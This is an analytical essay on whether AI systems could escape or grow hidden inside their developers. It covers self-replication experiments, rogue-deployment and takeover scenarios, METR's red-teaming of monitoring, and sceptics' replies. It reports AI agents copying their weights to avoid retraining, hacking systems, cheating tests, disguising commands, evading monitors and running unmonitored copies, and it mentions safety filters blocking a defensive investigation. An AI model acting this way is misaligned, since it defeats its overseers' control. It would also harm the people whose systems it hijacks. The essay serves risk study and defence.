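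Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, pointed to the cost of running a swarm of AI agents. An ordinary botnet costs little because the hijacked devices do the work, but a swarm also needs a model and the computing power to run it. A company that sells access to a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. Using an open-weight model avoids that control, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

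The two sides may be picturing different things. A hijacked home router or office laptop can't run a leading AI model, but it can carry out commands from one. A swarm could therefore control millions of ordinary devices from far fewer powerful machines, so the scarcity of those machines, which Thickstun points out, wouldn't rule out the botnet that Amodei fears. But defenders could target the powerful machines, and without them the devices would have no agent directing them. To survive such an attack, the swarm would need to run its model in many places at once, so whether it could copy itself would still matter.

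### Early tests of copying

Most experiments have tested only whether a model can copy itself when instructed to. A model that can do this may never do it unprompted, and even if its copies start up successfully, they may not last a week against people trying to remove them.

One of the first studies of AI self-replication was *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Pan and colleagues, in March 2025. The AI system had to transfer the model's complete weights to another machine, so that the copy could keep running even on a local network cut off from the internet. According to Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B managed this in 70% of attempts. But the researchers had given it direct access to the second machine, so they showed only that a fairly small model could copy itself to a computer already open to it.

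A month later, Black and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that grew out of work at Britain's AI Security Institute. It splits replication into four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a copy on new computers and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

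RepliBench also scored each group of tasks separately. An agent with a 7% chance of completing each of four consecutive steps, and no retries, would finish all four in about one of every 42,000 runs. An agent that could retry would do far better, but each failure might alert someone. By 2026 RepliBench was mostly of historical interest, because newer models had completed several of the stages in a single run.

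### Copying without being told to

If an AI could copy itself but did so only when told to, the danger would come mainly from the people instructing it, so several experiments have looked for copying that nobody requested. Air and colleagues describe one in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In tests, the model took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, versus 0.5% in the comparison group. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, cites work by Potter and colleagues in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to keep that model from being deleted.

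Researchers set up these situations to tempt the models, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary use. Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested models on everyday work instead. They put 21 models, counting some twice with different reasoning settings, in charge of an online service on a test cluster, a group of computers that work as one system. The instructions never mentioned copying. In the load-balancing task, requests were arriving faster than the service could handle. The model had to get the service working properly again, which it could do by starting more copies of it, up to the three that the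 task needed. Each model had ten trials, and the researchers counted a trial as overuse if the model made more copies than necessary.

Some models solved the problem without making extra copies. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten trials. Qwen-2.5-72b also solved the problem every time, so a test that measured only success would have rated the two models the same. But Qwen made too many copies in every trial, 66 in total.

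In another task, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it to save resources. The agent could succeed only by setting up a separate installation that the process wasn't shrinking. The two models' results were nearly the reverse of those in the earlier task. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten trials, while Qwen-2.5-72b never overused the cluster but also never found the solution. A model's tendency to copy itself therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and a good record on one task is weak evidence about how it will behave on another.

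Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. This wording makes the behaviour sound more like an escape than it was. The "copies" were extra instances of a service that the agents started inside one test cluster, using ordinary management tools. The closed models ran on their developers' computers throughout, so their weights never moved. In the task with the automatic shutdowns, the agents were told to keep the service running, which they could only do by creating a new installation. The study is better evidence of agents using excess resources under pressure than of agents wanting to escape.

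The study's claims about survival also rest on very few trials. o4-mini, an OpenAI model, copied itself in nine of ten trials, but in only two of ten when the researchers told it not to use any of the cluster's resources. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, it copied itself in three. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override a restriction, but the increase was only one trial. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying under the restriction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but according to their own figures, Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, though never more than the task needed.

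In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which includes a replication test under the threat of termination. The test has the same 21 entries and almost the same figures as the shutdown task in the earlier study, which also came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, elsewhere in the report but not in this test.

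In the full results, 14 of the 21 entries never managed to set up the separate installation. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in seven trials out of ten. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten trials but escaped the shutdowns in only two. Other agents kept adding copies to the installation that was being shut down, or made a second new installation because they failed to detect that the first had worked. An agent that made mistakes like these would be easy to notice on a real company's cluster, at least from the computing bill.

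The figures for Qwen3-32b are swapped between the two papers. Zhang and colleagues list more overuse when the model reasons before acting, and Liu and colleagues list more when it doesn't. The risk scores in the earlier paper match the later paper's figures, which suggests a labelling mistake. This matters because Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning tends to make agents more restrained.

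### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, combined hacking and copying in one task. They told an agent to break into another computer, install a complete working copy of a model there and check that the copy answered. Nobody helped the agent once a run had begun. They did more than 1,000 runs in all, with open-weight Qwen models and with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

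The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models couldn't, because their weights were on their developers' computers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The closed models' results show how well a highly capable agent can install a model, but not that Claude or GPT could steal its own weights.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
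|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
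| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Most of the improvement was in the copying, because Claude Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target computer in all 36 of its runs. It transferred the weights in only eight of them and got a working copy in two. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one chip, did as well as GPT-5.4.

Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. A refusal would also break a chain of copies, since each copy has to make the next one. But refusals are weak protection with an open-weight model. Its refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task, and people can train them away.

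Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one experiment they started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, while the last copy was still fully operational.

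That run proves a chain is possible but doesn't show how often one would succeed. In a larger set of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers restarted each new copy themselves. The success rate without refusals was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If success at each stage is independent, an agent with one attempt per stage would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

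But a rogue AI could try more than once. Its population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy needs more than 1/p attempts. That means at least 17 attempts at a 6% success rate and two at 81%. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days between an intruder entering a system and being detected (the *dwell time*). At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, so even a 6% success rate would allow rapid growth if there were enough suitable targets.

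If an AI's copies doubled every hour, one copy would become almost 17 million in a day, but the AI would probably run out of reachable machines with suitable chips long before then. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is likely to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but their experiment didn't test this. They gave the agent the name of each target and made sure each one had the right chips and enough storage. Every target also had one easy weakness and no security software to detect or block an attack.

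These limits may loosen as capable models get smaller and more organisations buy AI chips. Copying might also be hard to tell apart from normal work. The agents transferred about 119 gigabytes to install the larger model, a volume that would stand out in many offices but not in a company that moves models every day.

Thickstun said in September 2026 that fears of a takeover would seem more realistic with evidence that models could replicate on other systems. The experiment partly meets that request, since it had shown small models doing this four months earlier. His remark about scarce computers still applies to the largest models, and a rogue population of small ones might be too weak to do much. A copy might overcome that weakness by using its income to rent larger machines and run a better open-weight model, but this would also raise its costs.

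The companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed it among the ability thresholds that would require stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

### Whether the copies would last

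No experiment described here kept copies running for months while people tried to remove them. Palisade's chain lasted less than three hours, and no one tried to stop it. The *Singapore Consensus* makes a similar distinction between evidence about particular abilities, such as replication, and evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* divided autonomous replication into exfiltration and adaptation. Short tests on prepared machines can't measure adaptation well, because an AI outside a test would have to cope when a bank froze its account or a cloud company changed its rules.

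The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by international experts, concluded in February 2026 that AI agents couldn't yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. The agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. Researchers had demonstrated persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown, only in certain laboratory settings, and those demonstrations fell far short of robust persistence.

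Parts of this judgement are out of date. Air and colleagues cite an estimate from METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks more than five times as long as in February. *Signals in the Noise* said in June 2026 that agents couldn't replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, but it relied on work the AI Security Institute published in 2025. Air and colleagues say that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". They are right about copying from one prepared machine to another, but their experiment didn't test whether an AI could find its own machines, cover its own costs and avoid removal.

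A rough calculation suggests that an agent might be able to work alone for long enough to replicate itself by 2027 or 2028. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate. It put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. If two working weeks, or 80 hours, would be enough, the length of task that AI can complete would have to double about five more times. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours in spring 2027, within the period that Amodei named. If it doubled every seven months, the rate that *Signals in the Noise* uses, it would take until summer 2028.

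Even then, an agent that could complete two-week software tasks half the time might not be able to evade shutdown for two weeks. Software tasks usually stay the same while the agent works, but a security team changes its defences and a fraud victim calls the bank. Copies could also fail together. If they all used the same trick to pass identity checks, one change to the checks could stop them all from renting new machines.

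The first population of rogue AI copies would probably use an open-weight model, since nobody has to steal one. It would then be less capable than the best closed models, and people might catch it through its mistakes. That warning could lead cloud companies to check their customers more carefully before a stronger model escaped, but only if the companies didn't mistake the copies for ordinary fraudsters.

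## The view that an AI would grow inside the company that runs it

An escaped AI would have to find and keep its own computers, but one that stayed inside the company would have one of the world's largest collections of AI chips within reach. The company would also keep building more capable models, and the AI might be able to recruit them.

To use these advantages, the AI would need a *rogue deployment*, a set of copies running on its developer's computers without the developer's knowledge or oversight. The copies could be hard to pick out among the agents that staff start all day for ordinary work. But the developer would own all the machines they ran on, and could try to switch them all off as soon as it found out.

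### Cotra's argument of August 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR on how people might lose control of AI, was one of three outside researchers who investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. She published her own view of the incident in late August 2026. Platformer's newsletter column *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with taking over the AI company.

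Cotra gets the 50% by comparing the incident with typical misbehaviour from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its faulty program passed. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ambitious ways to cheat and cover their tracks. She thinks this change, in both what agents wanted and what they managed to do, covers more than half the distance from the earlier cheating to a takeover. The figure is not a probability, and it doesn't mean that half the time has gone. The scale also has no units, and the second half could be much harder than the first, since the agents only fooled an automatic examiner for a week, while a takeover would mean holding a company against its owners.

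She thinks the leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She doesn't predict that they will have used this ability by then, let alone taken over. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, she adds that such a deployment might already be possible, and that the companies could prevent it by dramatically improving their security.

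The agents could launch a group of unmonitored agents for a reason as petty as wanting to cheat on a task. In July, each agent had its own task and a fixed budget, and had to stop when it submitted an answer. Cotra thinks that if one of them had been able to launch new agents with monitoring turned off, it would probably have done so and told them to find better ways to cheat. The new agents would have had no task of their own to submit, so they would not have had to stop at that point. She imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them using a small share of the company's computing power.

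Next, the hidden agents would recruit newer models. Companies now train new models every few weeks, according to Cotra, and the swarm could send each one instructions for joining. If the swarm had broken further into the company's systems, it could tamper with the training data to make the new model loyal from the start. The swarm would then become more capable each time the company trained a better model.

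Recruiting is risky because any new model the swarm approaches might report it. If a new model arrived every three weeks, the swarm would have to approach about nine in six months. If each had a 10% chance of exposing the swarm, it would avoid exposure only 39% of the time. At 1% each, it would do so 91% of the time. The July incident suggests that the risk could be low. Platformer reports that the investigators found only three to six cases of agents considering telling a human, and that none did. But those agents were so alike that Patel compares them to one person. Their silence is therefore much weaker evidence about how the next model would behave than silence from a thousand independent agents would be.

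Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, including checking on AI. The swarm could weaken the monitoring or mislead the agents that staff use to investigate problems. Cotra doubts that people would piece the clues together, because agents already make so many careless mistakes that one more false report would look normal. Her investigation relied on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

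In the last step, governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems. Cotra expects countries to need AI strategists, drones and eventually robots to keep up with their rivals. A swarm that controlled how the company trained its models might then control weapons and factories too. But until machines could do all the physical work, the swarm would need people to keep the company and its suppliers running.

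Cotra thinks this route is more likely to end in takeover than an escape is, mainly because the best models and most of the chips are inside the companies. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028. An escaped model would have to compete with newer models that had far more chips, whereas a swarm inside the company could become part of those newer models.

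The least certain part of the argument is the change from cheating to lasting ambition, because an agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious use for an army. Cotra answers that a rogue deployment would develop under its own pressures, and that groups of agents which kept themselves going and recruited better models would outlast the rest. That could happen, but the agents in July had neither the time nor the permissions to show it. They also barely thought about the people who might be watching. A later group of agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but their activity was so conspicuous that the company's security staff quickly shut them down.

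Patel points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July. He doubts there was one, "because we'd see the fires from space by now". That would be a reason to doubt there was a swarm that would do something spectacular at once, but Cotra's swarm would wait for better models. The agents' noisiness is a better reason for doubt.

### Two stories with dates

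Cotra gives no dates for the steps after the first. Two stories published in 2025 follow similar routes and are more specific.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), is about a fictional company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 its model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, does most of the company's work, and has aims of its own. OpenBrain has asked Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Its first serious act against its makers is to sabotage the safety research that might expose it.

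People suspect Agent-4 almost immediately. By October, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that it is working against them, somebody leaks this to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then has two endings. In one, the committee fears losing to China and keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. Within months Agent-5 has won the trust of the people who could have stopped it, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, investigates and shuts Agent-4 off.

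People get much less warning in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. His story begins in February 2025 at a company called OpenEye, whose model U3 becomes able to do research far faster than its makers can follow. Some of them are uneasy, but the company continues because it is in a race. U3 starts to run unmonitored copies of itself in OpenEye's datacentre and later spreads to computers elsewhere. It helps start a war between the United States and China, and engineered diseases kill most of the population. People are too weak to defeat U3 by the time they recognise it as their enemy.

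| | *AI 2027* (ending in takeover) | Clymer's story |
|---|---|---|
| The AI first acts against its makers | September 2027, by sabotaging safety research | Once it does much of the company's research, by running unmonitored copies |
| People suspect it | By October 2027 | Early unease, but no effective suspicion before it has spread |
| It is too late | Probably around the end of 2027, when Agent-5 has won people's trust | Probably before the war, when copies are running in many places |
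| The story ends | 2030 or later | About two years after February 2025 |

Neither story marks an exact point of no return, so the third row is an interpretation. The difference in the second row matters more. Clymer's characters fail to recognise the danger, while those in *AI 2027* recognise it within about a month, and their survival then depends on one vote. Better detection might save OpenEye, but OpenBrain already has the evidence and needs a reason to act on it.

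A story of this kind can show that a series of steps fits together and which step the others depend on, but not that the steps are likely, because the author decides how careless the staff are and whether the AI's plans work. The dates come mostly from an assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research. If AI doubles the pace instead of multiplying it by fifty, the same plot takes years longer, and people have more chances to interrupt it.

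Clymer's schedule has turned out to be too fast. His two years run out in February 2027, and as of December 2026 there has been no war or pandemic of the sort he describes. The important dates in *AI 2027* are still ahead, and it presents 2027 as a particularly likely year without confidently predicting it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team concludes in January 2027 that the company's model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Real models were already copying themselves between prepared computers in May 2026, though nobody has shown that they could survive for long. Misbehaving agents cooperated on a large scale in July 2026, more than a year before Agent-4's sabotage in the scenario, but they were much clumsier than Agent-4.

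### METR's test of the first step

Cotra and both stories assume that agents could start a rogue deployment. METR examined this assumption in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a priority.

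Wiblin (2026), in a video about the report, sorts the evidence into motive, opportunity and means. The motive came from training that rewards models for appearing to succeed. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model had to use an older model through an account that had run out of credit, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power mid-task has a reason to take more, even if it has no long-term plan.

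METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. Many agents had the same permissions as the employees who ran them, and they could start some work that wasn't monitored. Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But he planned his attacks in private notes, and METR says that monitors able to read those notes would have caught him almost immediately. A model at the time could not have kept such plans private, because it had to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. Rein estimated that a malicious model would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would need to take many actions to achieve anything important.

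The models' abilities were very uneven. They could finish some software projects that would take an expert weeks, provided they could easily check their progress. They were much worse at stealth and strategy. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past the company's monitoring, and the models did little better than chance at telling the two apart. In a test of commercial judgement, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

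METR's finding is far from Cotra's scenario. The opening that Rein found was enough to run about one copy of a leading model. Growing from one copy to 100 takes nearly seven doublings, and reaching 10,000 takes just over 13. If the company caught the swarm after three weeks, the swarm would have to double about every three days to reach 100 copies first, or about every 38 hours to reach 10,000. An agent with control of a whole cluster could skip most of this growth, which is why the administrator access in July was more worrying than the small gaps in Anthropic's monitoring.

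METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' wishes. In 25, the agent both exceeded its permitted role and used some form of deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had used it.

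The list can't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and took 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so a company that disclosed more would look worse. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld more serious cases. Still, it knew of no agent that, outside an artificial scenario, had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The agents in July came closer to hiding the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues studied, agents had disguised commands as other commands, although the disguises the researchers found were fairly obvious.

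### A low risk that depends on weak models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect everything they do. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such aims. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

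METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the risk in July had probably been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it redacted nothing.

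If models are safe mainly because they are bad at deception, they may stop being safe when they improve. METR had far more access for its second review, which found signs of rapid improvement. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra's swarm would need that kind of progress for its successors to keep improving.

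### Whether the company would find it first

Companies have strong reasons to look for a rogue deployment, which would use up expensive chips, might ruin a valuable model and could destroy customers' trust. They also own the machines and keep the records, so they can search thoroughly. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights. Wiblin reports that Anthropic fixed one weakness within a day of Rein finding it.

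Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large such a search can be. The company first checked about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial pass. The scan found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

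This is good evidence that a company can search its records on a huge scale once it has a reason to, but weaker evidence that a search would find a rogue deployment. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, which agents working inside a datacentre might not need. It also covered only transcripts that the company had kept, so it would have missed a swarm that ran with recording turned off. The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months, although nobody seems to have been hiding it.

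A warning might also lead companies to improve their safeguards before agents become better at hiding. After the July incident, OpenAI announced changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to make it safer. She allows that security could improve faster than the agents do, in which case her six-month forecast could be wrong.

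Past warnings have had mixed results, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents it discusses partly to Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This tendency persisted even though, according to the paper, the company had described it in earlier reports on its models. Cotra adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the existing tests. A company that withdraws each model it catches misbehaving could eventually be left with a model that behaves well or one whose misbehavior it hasn't detected.

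## The view that the window would be short or lead nowhere

Sceptics doubt that an AI could misbehave in secret for long, or that it would gain much by doing so. The window would be short if the AI soon gave itself away, but it might last for years without mattering if the AI stayed hidden and gained little. They have four arguments, which rest on different facts, so one can fail while the others hold.

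### Growth leaves traces

An AI needs chips, electricity and money to grow, and getting them leaves traces. Renting chips produces bills, using them without permission slows down the owner's machines, and copying a model causes a lot of network traffic. A population of AIs large enough to do much harm should therefore be too large to stay hidden.

Outside experts argued much of this case in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an article about Palisade's experiment with models that copied themselves between prepared machines. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model was nothing like copying a worm, a small program that spreads itself between computers. He thought a model as powerful as Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest, needed too many resources to replicate itself. The experts also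 expected hundreds of gigabytes moving across a monitored company network to look suspicious.

The argument holds only if dangerous models keep needing scarce hardware and somebody investigates odd uses of it. The need for scarce hardware is already weakening, since one of the models that copied itself in Palisade's tests runs on a single chip. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. They designed it to run an AI model on the chips of the computers it infects and to use that model to work out how to infect more. Because such a virus runs on stolen chips, it creates no bill that an auditor could question. Stolen chips can also bring in money. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that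 an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

The virus is a good answer to the point about costs, but only for small models. Leading models need expensive chips, and the owners of those chips tend to notice when they slow down. So outside the developer's own computers, the argument still holds for the most capable AIs, but a modest population of weaker ones might last a long time.

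This view is much less convincing inside an AI company, where the chips, electricity and payments are already in place. Suppose a company runs a million chips at $2 an hour each, or about $1.5 billion a month. A rogue deployment on 1,000 of them would account for about $1.5 million, or 0.1% of that bill, and a research team could waste that much by accident. Those chips could run about a hundred copies of a model that needs ten chips per copy. A hundred copies of the company's best model, running nonstop with access to the company's code, might be enough to cause serious trouble.

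### Rivals and defenders

The economist Robin Hanson has long objected to stories in which a single AI outgrows the world before anyone notices. He does expect AI to matter. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade. Afterwards it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. But Hanson points out that individual innovations are usually tiny next to the whole economy, which is why growth has been fairly steady. An AI that improves quickly may never get ahead if everyone else is improving quickly too.

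A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of the resources that the rest of the world has. It would need about 20 doublings to catch up with a world that stood still. If the AI's resources double every d years and the world's double every D years, catching up takes

20 / (1/d − 1/D) years.

An AI that doubles every two months would catch up with today's economy in about 3.4 years. If the rest of the world were doubling every three months, the AI would need ten years, and if the world were also doubling every two months, the AI would never catch up.

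Hanson argues that, to win, a lone AI would have to find far better improvements than anyone else and keep them from its owners and their competitors, who would pay a fortune for them. Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson about this in 2008, replies that an intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Neither can settle the matter with past examples, because no earlier technology could redesign itself.

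However, Hanson's critics can more easily reply that an AI doesn't have to outgrow the world to do terrible harm. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" requires only enough power to cause a catastrophe, and an AI might have that with a tiny share of the world's resources. Rival AIs might not side with people either, and could leave them worse off even while stopping any one system from winning. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the idea that an AI could secretly rise to world domination, but much weaker against the idea that it could secretly gain enough power to cause a catastrophe.

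People can also use AI to defend themselves. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that the abilities that let models attack computers also let them analyse threats and build defences. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) concludes that, without an international agreement on AI, "we need the best AI on the defense". If defenders' models improve as fast as attackers' models, an AI that gets better at hiding may gain no extra time.

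In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial AI models to investigate an attack, but their safety filters blocked the attempt, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (MINT Research, 2026). Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the attackers had already taken everything they wanted, although some people described the episode as a heroic defence. GLM-5.2 read the records afterwards and explained some technical details, but it didn't identify the culprit. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible.

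Alexander is right that the episode is poor evidence for AI defence, since the defenders' model stopped nothing. But part of the problem was overcautious filtering, which companies can fix. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration with the filters led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations that promised to develop and share open security tools.

Better tools will not reach everyone at once. The Associated Press notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water-treatment systems can take years to install fixes. An AI trying to hide would presumably choose the systems that are slow to get fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are otherwise sceptical of takeover stories, think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, though they say nobody can be certain yet.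 The reply to the argument from defenders therefore succeeds for now, because although AI might one day shorten the window a great deal, this is too uncertain to rely on.

### Ability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both known for their work at Princeton University, doubt that an AI would succeed just by staying hidden and becoming brilliant. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

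The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan saying on a podcast that "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself". He said it also depends on the AI's surroundings, which people control. A model may have the knowledge to run a bank, but it can't move the bank's money until someone gives it an account and permission. Banks, hospitals and ministries can all refuse to give an AI that kind of access.

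Even when people agree, they may be slow. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in AI itself will. Its example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A secretive AI would face similar delays, and it couldn't complain about them without drawing attention to itself.

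An AI can avoid asking for permission by breaking in, and the July agents did. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attacks on computers are unusual in that agents can carry them out on their own. They also admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These are large concessions on the question of hidden growth, because a hacker can take computing power, money and access to an AI company's systems. Hacking helps less with factories and laboratories, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point about robots and supply chains.

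The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve without a sudden break. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and names recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as one that could occur. In November, Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, and took this as a sign that agents couldn't yet do open-ended research. This is a fair test of whether an agent can replace a scientist, but an agent could speed up AI research a lot without ever writing a good paper. METR has since found signs of rapid improvement at Anthropic.

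Forecasters disagree about how likely such a break is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, his estimate implies a one-in-five chance that the main condition of the "normal technology" argument will fail in little more than two years.

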